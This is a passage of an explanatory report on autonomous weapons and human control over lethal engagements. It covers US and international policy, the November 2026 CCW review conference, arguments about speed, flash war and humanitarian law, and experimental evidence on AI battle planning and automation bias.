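# Machine-speed warfare and human-in-the-loop control of weapons

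## What the dispute is about and what governments have decided

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Since around 1980, warships have carried autonomous guns that find and shoot down incoming missiles. Drones, cheap sensors and artificial intelligence have since made it possible to build many more weapons with this ability. Governments, armed forces and campaigners disagree about how much a person must still decide.

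Much of the disagreement is about the claim that attacks now move faster than people can decide, so a military that requires a person to approve each shot will lose to one that does not. "Machine-speed warfare" is the usual name for fighting in which software sets the pace. Those who press for more autonomy include many US defence officials, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (a panel created by Congress that reported in 2021), the weapons maker Anduril and the software company Palantir. Those who want binding limits include the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch, the Vatican and many AI researchers.

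### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one use of force against one target, and it has five steps. On a warship under missile attack, the radar first picks up an object low over the water (detection). The combat system compares its speed, height and course with those of known aircraft and missiles, and labels it a missile (identification). The officer on watch, or the software, decides whether to shoot (decision). The ship fires a gun or launches an interceptor (firing), and the radar checks whether the threat is gone (assessment).

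With a human *in the loop*, the weapon fires only after a person approves that particular engagement. With a human *on the loop*, the system runs through all five steps by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody approves, watches or can step in. If the officer does nothing, the ship holds its fire when the human is in the loop but shoots when the human is on the loop.

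The difference matters because a person may not have time to approve every shot. Suppose the radar first detects the missile 30 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second it arrives in 100 seconds, and an officer who needs 15 seconds for each approval can make six. At 900 metres a second it arrives in 33 seconds, enough for two. An attacker who fires ten missiles at once, in what soldiers call a saturation attack, can therefore overwhelm the approval process however good the ship's guns are. Real margins are tighter, since the interceptor also needs time to fly. A person on the loop faces the same time limit, because the officer must notice a mistaken shot before stopping it, and there may not be time for that either. These limits don't apply to a strike on a building that has stood in the same place for years.

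Decision-support systems are a separate category from autonomous weapons. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which US forces used against Iran in 2026, combines satellite images, drone video and other data and proposes targets on a screen. It does much of the detecting and identifying, but a person approves the target and a separate weapon strikes it. Because a human formally stays in the loop, rules written for autonomous weapons mostly do not cover such software, even though it can greatly speed up killing. The boundary between the two categories is contested. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a Pentagon push to put AI into weapons while nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

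### United States policy

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. Its central standard is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not require a human in the loop. Its definition of an autonomous weapon includes systems that operators can override but that need no further input after activation, and it permits such systems subject to conditions.

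Much of the required judgment therefore comes before the engagement, when people design the weapon, test it, and decide where and for how long to switch it on. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or request operator input. The drafters were not aiming for zero risk. They wrote in the glossary that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

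The directive treats a weapon as *semi-autonomous* if an operator has chosen the individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A drone that an operator sends against one column is therefore semi-autonomous, even if software steers it over the last stretch (terminal guidance). A drone programmed to hit any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank does not count as a specific group.

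A weapon classified as autonomous needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design allows for appropriate human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before fielding, they also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

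Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they engage only equipment and defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The same exemption covers supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for any other weapon in cases of urgent military need.

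The exemption accepts the argument from speed in the case where it is strongest. American policy has never required an officer to approve each shot at a volley of incoming missiles. The remaining dispute is whether the same permission should cover attack as well as defence, and human targets as well as equipment.

Officials sometimes describe the policy differently. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is wrong in the ordinary sense of "in the loop", because the directive allows weapons that fire while an operator only watches. The official may have meant only that some person is responsible for the weapon's use, which is a true but much weaker claim.

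In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. The memorandum was dated 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. As of early December the department appears not to have published a new version, though it may have revised the directive without releasing it. Until a new version is published, the 2023 text is the best public guide to the policy.

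The memorandum itself contains hints of the direction. It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be controllable, but defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A weapon with a human on the loop would meet that definition, and the public text does not require a person to approve each engagement.

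The order worried some in Congress. Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later to ask how a rewrite on such a short deadline would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. He also argued that if hastily fielded weapons can cause incidents that lead the United States to lose its foreign bases, adversaries have a reason to trick the weapons into causing such incidents. Michael Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he saw an opportunity for Congress to write the human role in decisions to use force into law.

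The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried something close to that in its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and puts some content into it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them, and to intervene or end an engagement;
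- include fail-safes that return them to manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The draft would also turn the directive's review process into law, set up a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee's text is not binding until Congress passes it, but its rules would then be harder to change than the directive, which a defense secretary can rewrite without Congress. The rules still describe a human on the loop. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it assigns the checking of weapons to a testing office whose budget the department wants to cut by two-thirds.

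The Pentagon is also reorganising around these weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters meant to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the services (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command needs legislation, and its target date is 1 October 2027. An internal memo of 30 November set interim deadlines, including the choice of a commander by 7 January 2027, and stated that the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's stated mission is to buy, build and sustain uncrewed systems in quantity. That mission does not settle who approves a shot, but the command will give autonomy a powerful institutional advocate.

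Targeting doctrine may be shifting too. According to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), Bloomberg reported in June 2026, from internal documents, that the Pentagon had revised its rules for choosing targets and expected AI to play a "more important role". This account deserves caution because Life.ru is a Russian outlet with state funding. Its headline, which says the Pentagon will entrust the choice of targets to AI, also goes well beyond the claim it attributes to Bloomberg.

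### Other governments' formulas

Other governments use different wording, most of which leaves similar latitude. British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits allies to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to clear human responsibility. In 2022, China proposed that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five traits to be banned, the ban would cover hardly any weapon that a military would want to buy. Russia considers human control important for complying with the law, but holds that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control.

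The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. They agree to review weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train personnel, test systems for clearly defined uses, and keep the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and it does not commit states to having a person approve each use of force.

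### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have tried to agree on something firmer mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on particular weapons. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They decide by consensus, which in practice gives each member a veto.

In 2026 the mandate of the CCW's expert group was about to run out, and a review conference in November would decide what came next. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters in March that progress was urgently needed (Le Poidevin, 2026). Several states wanted binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life cycle. American negotiators would not accept fixed thresholds that might constrain operations, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an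 analysis from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point.

On 4 September the group adopted a report by consensus. The report describes lethal autonomous weapons, requires human judgment and control to ensure compliance with the law, and includes measures on risk and accountability. In den Bosch called this "a monumental result". Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Both remarks come from a machine-generated transcript of a preparatory meeting that month, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

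Campaigners wanted the conference to open treaty negotiations based on this text. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) had urged states in January to adopt a mandate for a legally binding instrument, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) repeated the call in August, asking for a new protocol to the convention. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC also jointly backed negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama put forward the proposal for the conference itself.

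Russia had explained its opposition in a working paper (Russian Federation, 2024), which stated that existing international law applies in full to these weapons and "does not need to be adapted". At the September meeting, its delegate said there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons have big advantages which could reduce the harm that humanitarian law exists to prevent. In a 2025 statement, the Russian Federation had praised the expert group as the place to balance humanitarian concerns against "legitimate defense interests". Russia thus wanted the talks to continue, but not to lead to new restrictions.

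The United States also holds that existing law is enough, and it prefers a shared reading of that law to a new treaty with new prohibitions. In a 2025 statement, it called the expert group the best forum for multilateral work on the subject and asked other countries to endorse its Draft Articles, which explain how current humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Eleven states had endorsed them by then.

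The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately objected to the agenda. Delegations continued informally to get around the veto, but Russia kept out observers, including the European Union. At a session in September, its delegate had explained that observers had used earlier meetings for what he called "accusatory, politicized statements" against member states. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026) covers both sessions.

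*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his adjectives should be treated with caution, but his sequence of drafts is specific and fits the news reports. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states would have accepted a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the draft was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed words. The draft now included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

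On Friday afternoon the screen showed a "framework protocol", a term that apparently nobody could explain. Over the following hours the majority retreated to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then gave up the presumption too. At about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions"; its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

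The change of verb matters because states negotiate a protocol when they mean to adopt it as law, but they can elaborate an instrument for years and finish with voluntary guidelines.

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. News reports suggest that Russia did most of the open blocking, but that more countries resisted than his headline implies. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico and NPR, reports that the United States asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and that two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a hybrid of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. So the majority that supported a protocol did not include most of the countries that build advanced weapons.

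Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but granted that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome.

A group of government experts will now work on the instrument and report back in 2028. Its members may still propose binding rules, but any state can block them, and until then the CCW places no specific limits on autonomous weapons. Løvold concludes that governments that want a treaty will have to seek it elsewhere. The bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 both came from talks outside the CCW, after CCW members failed to reach consensus on a ban, but the United States and Russia have joined neither.

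## The arguments from speed, escalation and law

The case for letting software decide on engagements has three premises: some attacks leave a person too little time to decide, software can decide in that time and well enough to be trusted, and rivals will use such software whatever anyone else does. If all three are true, a country that insists on human approval for each engagement will be defeated, and a treaty requiring that approval would only handicap the countries that obeyed it.

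People who make the argument from speed use "speed" for four different problems: too little warning time, too many targets, a jammed radio link, and the fear that a rival will delegate to machines first. Each problem has its own remedies, some of which keep a person in the loop.

### Four problems called speed

A missile that skims the sea gives little warning because the Earth is curved, and a ship's radar cannot see below its horizon. The distance at which the missile first appears is roughly:

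distance in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with heights in metres

A radar 20 metres above the water picks up a missile flying at a height of 5 metres when the missile is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second the missile arrives in roughly 90 seconds, and at 800 metres a second in about 35 seconds.

The officer on watch gets only part of that time. Suppose the ship needs 10 seconds to track and classify the missile, and must hit it at least 5 kilometres out with an interceptor that takes 6 seconds to get there. The officer then has about 59 seconds to decide on the slower missile and 12 on the faster one. If each approval takes 15 seconds, the officer has time for three approvals in the first case and none in the second. The first premise is true here. A navy can gain time by putting the radar on an aircraft, though not every ship has one overhead. From 5,000 metres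 up, the radar can detect the same missile about 300 kilometres away, which gives over six minutes even at the higher speed.

Large numbers of targets make human control difficult even when each target is slow. Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities involved about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 missiles in October 2025, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. A Shahed flies at about 50 metres a second and takes about half an hour to cover 100 kilometres, so there is plenty of time to judge any one of them, but hundreds may need judging in a night. More operators would help, but people are expensive, and CSIS counts three to six people for every small drone that hits a target. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), the defence analyst Paul Scharre expects massive swarms to overwhelm human defenders, who will respond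 with more autonomy of their own.

An attacker partly chooses how many targets to strike. A commander who wants to strike a thousand sites in a day creates the shortage of review time and could ease it by striking fewer. There can be good military reasons not to, since some targets move, but the enemy has not imposed the deadline the way it does when it fires a missile.

When the radio link is jammed, an operator may have plenty of time to decide but no way to communicate with the weapon. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, calls this the strongest operational case for autonomy, but points out that jamming also prevents anyone from calling back a weapon that has gone wrong. Terminal guidance solves part of the problem if an operator can choose the target before the link fails. If jamming covers the whole area and the operator never sees a target, the drone must find one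 by itself or abandon the mission.

The fear of a rival is the hardest of the four to test. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, argues that a cycle in which a person makes the decision can never run faster than human speed, and that adversaries may not accept this limit. Its best evidence comes from computer security, where the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack on it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. This is a strong argument for automatic patching but a weaker one for missiles and drones, which take just as long to arrive whether a person or a program launched them.

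Evidence about what rivals have built is also weak. CSIS warns that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine", but says in the same paper that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest.

### The American case for delegation

In 2020 US General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then led the command responsible for defending North America, told senators that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to operate at "the speed of relevance". Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in 2024 that he no longer thought it possible to keep a person in the loop for every autonomous decision. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) includes both statements. O'Shaughnessy also said that people must still make certain key decisions for ethical reasons.

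The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) made the fullest official argument from speed in 2021. Its *Final Report Executive Summary* called facing machine-speed adversaries without AI "an invitation to disaster", because people could not keep up with swarms or missile attacks unaided. That argument supports giving people help, which decision-support systems can provide.

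NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* argues that once a person has authorised an engagement against a target or group of targets, a weapon can complete the later steps, including firing, and the person remains accountable. In the commission's view, how often someone should step in depends on the setting. A weapon that operates for a long time in a city needs more frequent authorisation than one under water or in space. The commission considered requiring people to approve every step "neither realistic nor desirable", and feared that such a rule would push commanders towards unguided weapons that do more collateral damage.

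Few critics want a rule that strict. A person could approve each target once and leave the guidance to software, and commanders would then have no reason to go back to unguided bombs.

The commission rejected a global ban because states had not agreed on a definition and could not verify compliance, which would require short-notice inspections of the code inside each other's weapons. It also argued that promises from Russia and China "likely would be empty ones", so a ban would mainly constrain countries that keep their word, and that a ban could divide the United States from allies who joined. The commission did not rule out limits on particular technologies if states could one day verify them.

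NSCAI considered delegation risky. It warned that competition could favour weapons that react faster and leave less time for oversight, and that faster warfare would leave less time to de-escalate. If so, competing to build faster weapons creates some of the time pressure that people use to justify building them.

### The case for binding limits

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues mainly from unpredictability. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, because it strikes whatever its sensors match to a general profile, such as a shape or heat signature. A weapon set to strike trucks that soldiers have borrowed may hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Speed makes the problem worse because a soldier can become a protected person within seconds by surrendering or being wounded,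 and a supervisor may notice too late to stop the strike.

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would limit all other autonomous weapons by target, place, duration and scale. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, only where no civilians are present, and only with a person able to step in and switch them off.

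A ship's automatic missile defence could meet these conditions, so the ICRC's proposal, like the American exemption, largely allows delegation where warning time is shortest. The proposal would rule out a weapon that searches for vehicles in places where civilians live.

Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed "meaningful human control" as a standard in 2013. Under this standard, a person must have enough information, time and power to decide on an attack and answer for it, so a token click on a screen is not enough. The group welcomed the ICRC's combination of bans and regulation in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*. Human Rights Watch also warns that autonomous weapons could threaten human rights outside war, for instance if police or border guards acquire them. Stop Killer Robots argues that a machine which selects people from sensor data reduces them to objects,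 however accurate it is.

Defenders of delegation reply that a ban nobody can verify rewards cheats. The objection is serious because a software update could turn a weapon that waits for approval into one that does not, and wreckage might not show whether a person or the software chose the target. Supporters of a treaty can point to the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which has no inspection system, but few armies thought they needed blinding lasers to win. Unverified rules can still shape what companies sell and what law-abiding armies buy, though they offer much less protection against a determined cheat.

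### Flash war

A flash war is fighting that starts or escalates because automated systems react to each other before people can intervene. Scharre has compared the danger to the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. After a large automated order to sell stock-index futures, high-speed trading programs began rapidly buying and selling the contracts among themselves. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent before recovering most of the loss within minutes. The recovery began after the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

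That pause suggests that the trouble lay in delegating decisions to machines without a way to halt them. An exchange can halt all traders at once, but no one can do that for two armies. A country that pauses alone may be attacked while it waits. Fear of such an attack leads countries to delegate and also discourages them from building in pauses.

Some limits work even if only one side adopts them. A military can let software shoot down incoming missiles but require a person to order any strike on the launcher. It can also confine a weapon to a small area or give it few rounds. CNAS compares two cyber weapons, Stuxnet and Russia's NotPetya. Stuxnet, which was aimed at Iranian centrifuges, spread to 150 countries, but its safeguards prevented collateral damage. NotPetya had no safeguards and caused $10 billion in damage. The comparison supports built-in limits, though neither program was reacting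 to an opposing one.

The risk of flash war is therefore a strong argument against automatic retaliation and a weaker one against automatic defence. The idea rests on an analogy with flash crashes in financial markets, and there is no confirmed case. Missiles and drones also take minutes or hours to arrive, which gives people chances to intervene that traders did not have. Cyberattacks are more like flash crashes because they can leave people less time to react.

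### Nuclear launch

Nuclear war puts leaders under extreme time pressure, since a missile can cross between continents in about half an hour. Yet governments most firmly resist letting machines decide when the decision is whether to use nuclear weapons.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He was right. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. Petrov had minutes to decide and some knowledge of what an attack should look like, so his example is little evidence of how well an officer with 12 seconds would judge.

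The NSCAI wanted the United States to declare that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China, though it accepted that AI could help with early warning. It granted that nobody could verify such promises but thought they could still be stabilising. This is hard to reconcile with its case against a ban on autonomous weapons, where it treated the lack of verification as close to decisive. The United States would have given up little by making a nuclear promise, because it had no wish to automate launch.

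The commission also doubted that China would agree. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty and has no inspections, but it shows that rivals can at least agree on a limit in principle. Nuclear powers can also hide missiles on submarines that survive a first strike, which gives them time to decide that a ship with a missile 30 seconds away does not have.

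### What humanitarian law requires

International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions. No treaty explicitly requires a person to approve each strike. Some duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC concludes that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot pass that judgment to a machine.

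If a whole operation counts as one attack, a single legal judgment at launch might cover dozens of strikes. The ICRC instead treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. The user need not approve every shot as it happens, but must be satisfied beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful throughout the area and period of use, which is feasible only under tight limits.

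The legal scholar Tim McFarland takes the more permissive view that no rule of humanitarian law necessarily precludes "a degree of reliance on machines". JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a commentary by Elliot Winter, places this outside the weight of scholarly and diplomatic opinion. McFarland's view is closer to that opinion than it sounds, since the ICRC also accepts that machines can perform technical tasks. The important factor is how much can change between the human judgment and the strike. A ship's crew that activates its defences during a raid on the open sea can foresee nearly everything the guns might hit, but someone who sends a drone to search a district for hours cannot foresee its targets as fully. The law is therefore easiest to satisfy in ship defence, where the argument from speed is also strongest.

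The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could eventually obey the law better than soldiers, because they feel no fear or anger and can hold fire at the risk of their own destruction. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey replies that software cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters or weigh proportionality. Two philosophers raise moral objections. Peter Asaro holds that justice requires human judgment in a decision to kill, and Robert Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous machine.

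Better AI could overturn Sharkey's objection, and AI has improved enormously since he first made it. But accuracy in one place does not guarantee accuracy in another. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Maven's image recognition, trained on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan, was of little use in Ukraine in 2022 until it received local images. Asaro's objection would hold even if the AI were perfectly accurate. Sparrow's is easier to answer, because a state could hold commanders and manufacturers responsible for what they chose to field.

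### Two intermediate proposals

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. The group argues that people grasp almost nothing of a situation in under three seconds and gain little further understanding after about seven, citing research that includes a study of drivers in automated cars.

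A five-second delay would make almost no difference to an attacker in most strikes, so under the proposal advocates of speed would have to defend it where their argument is weakest. It is less clear that the delay would achieve much. The same paper defends five seconds as a bare minimum but also states that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot process and override a machine's recommendation. By that standard, five seconds would be too short. If twenty windows open at once, one operator has only a quarter of a second for each.

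*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that direct control cancels the speed advantage of autonomy, and that officers should treat machines more like subordinates. A commander would state the purpose of a mission, its limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine would work out the rest.

Their worked example is a robot vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a 7 per cent detour, the vehicle's message fails to get through, and it goes ahead anyway. That is sensible for an ambulance, but a weapon that did the equivalent would relax a limit on where or what it may attack because it could not reach its commander. According to JURIST, the chair of the UN expert group proposed the opposite rule in April 2026, that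 states should ensure a weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its own mission.

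## What experiments, war games and surveys show

Researchers have tested whether software can decide quickly and well, which delegation depends on, and whether people supervising it actually judge what it proposes. The results on speed are much clearer than the results on judgment.

### How much faster the machines are

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software developers worked alongside battle managers, the staff who match aircraft and weapons to targets, and had about two weeks to build tools to help them.

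In the second trial, six company teams and one military team wrote software to pick the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools answered in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as people working alone, with accuracy "on par with human performance". Major General Robert Claude was less positive in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said staff had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software had produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but not all ten would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather, and catching them takes expertise.

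Both accounts could be true, because people also produce a lot of bad plans. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, that American, British and Canadian operators in the third trial typically took about 19 minutes to draw up their options, and only 48 per cent of those were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted these results with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms had made subtle errors.

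The 97 per cent is the best score among several tools, while the 48 per cent describes typical human work. The simulation also could not fully model weather, one of the things that had caused problems for the software in the second trial, so staff announced airfield closures and delays by hand. The figures come from the Air Force, which wants the programme to succeed and decides what to release. It held another sprint in 2026, after which Henley (2026) wrote that such teamwork can "significantly accelerate the joint kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

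Even if the numbers hold up, they don't show how long an officer needs to check a machine's plan, which matters most for human control. In the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who tried to check all of one tool's solutions in an hour would have had about 0.6 seconds for each. In practice, officers would look only at the top few, so much of the decision would depend on how the software ranked them.

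Air combat is a more direct test of reaction speed. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which software from a small company called Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated close combat. The simulator gave the software the other aircraft's exact position, which real sensors do not. By September 2023 AI was flying a modified F-16, the X-62A, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 over California. Safety pilots on board did not have to take over during the fights, but DARPA did not disclose who won. The tests are good evidence that software can outfly people in some conditions, but they did not test whether it can tell whom to shoot at, because the organisers had decided beforehand that the other aircraft was the opponent.

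### Whether supervisors still exercise judgment

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on automation bias in which 135 students, and then 423 people online, played drone operators. Each participant saw eight pictures in a row, for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on every picture to mark enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a second opinion, which was in fact random. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

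When the robot contradicted them, people changed their answer 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. In the first experiment, their accuracy fell from 72 per cent before the robot spoke to 54 per cent after it contradicted them. In the second, it fell from 65 to 41 per cent.

Haste cannot explain this, because participants could take as long as they liked. Extra time helped them little, though, because the picture no longer contained the answer and nobody told them whether the robot had been right in earlier rounds. Switching is reasonable if you are unsure and think your adviser is better than you, and participants in the second experiment did rate the robot as more capable than themselves. So the result applies best to operators who have no independent way to check a recommendation. The researchers acknowledge that the task bears no resemblance to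 how militaries identify threats.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 10 or 7 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. They did so 23 per cent of the time, including changes to both right and wrong answers. Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more likely to change their answers on an AI's advice. The estimated chance of doing so was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most.

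This may not be bias, because someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, the average participant got 2.65 out of 5 right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who took the same test, with 702 of the earlier participants who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds, against 9.0 per cent for the civilians. These figures are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

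This is the best evidence so far that military education protects people from automation bias, but it isn't proof, as the researchers acknowledge. The cadets were volunteers, took the test three years after the civilians, and got 77 per cent right in practice, against the civilians' 52 per cent. The difference in automation bias remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. Horowitz helped to write the Pentagon's 2023 directive and Samotin works at West Point, so it would be good for other researchers to repeat the study, preferably with serving officers.

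The cadets and civilians also rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, in 44 and 45 per cent of rounds. It would be wrong to rely on these figures to conclude that people distrust good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, although that is their face-value reading.

The paper describes counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the number of rounds is about what one would expect if the count included every easier round with AI advice. Participants who kept an answer the AI had agreed with may therefore have been counted as rejecting its advice.

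Neither aircraft study isolates the effect of time. The harder rounds had both a shorter time limit and a more obscured picture, so either change could explain why Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched about three percentage points more often in those rounds. Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary only the time allowed for a targeting decision. Nobody appears to have tested the five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt.

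People may be warier of machines on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants with a robot adviser often doubted that it understood morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. But these findings come from participants' written accounts of their own reasoning, and people don't always notice when they defer to a machine.

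### What helps, and how many machines one person can watch

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they heard that testing was still under way. The matched civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases.

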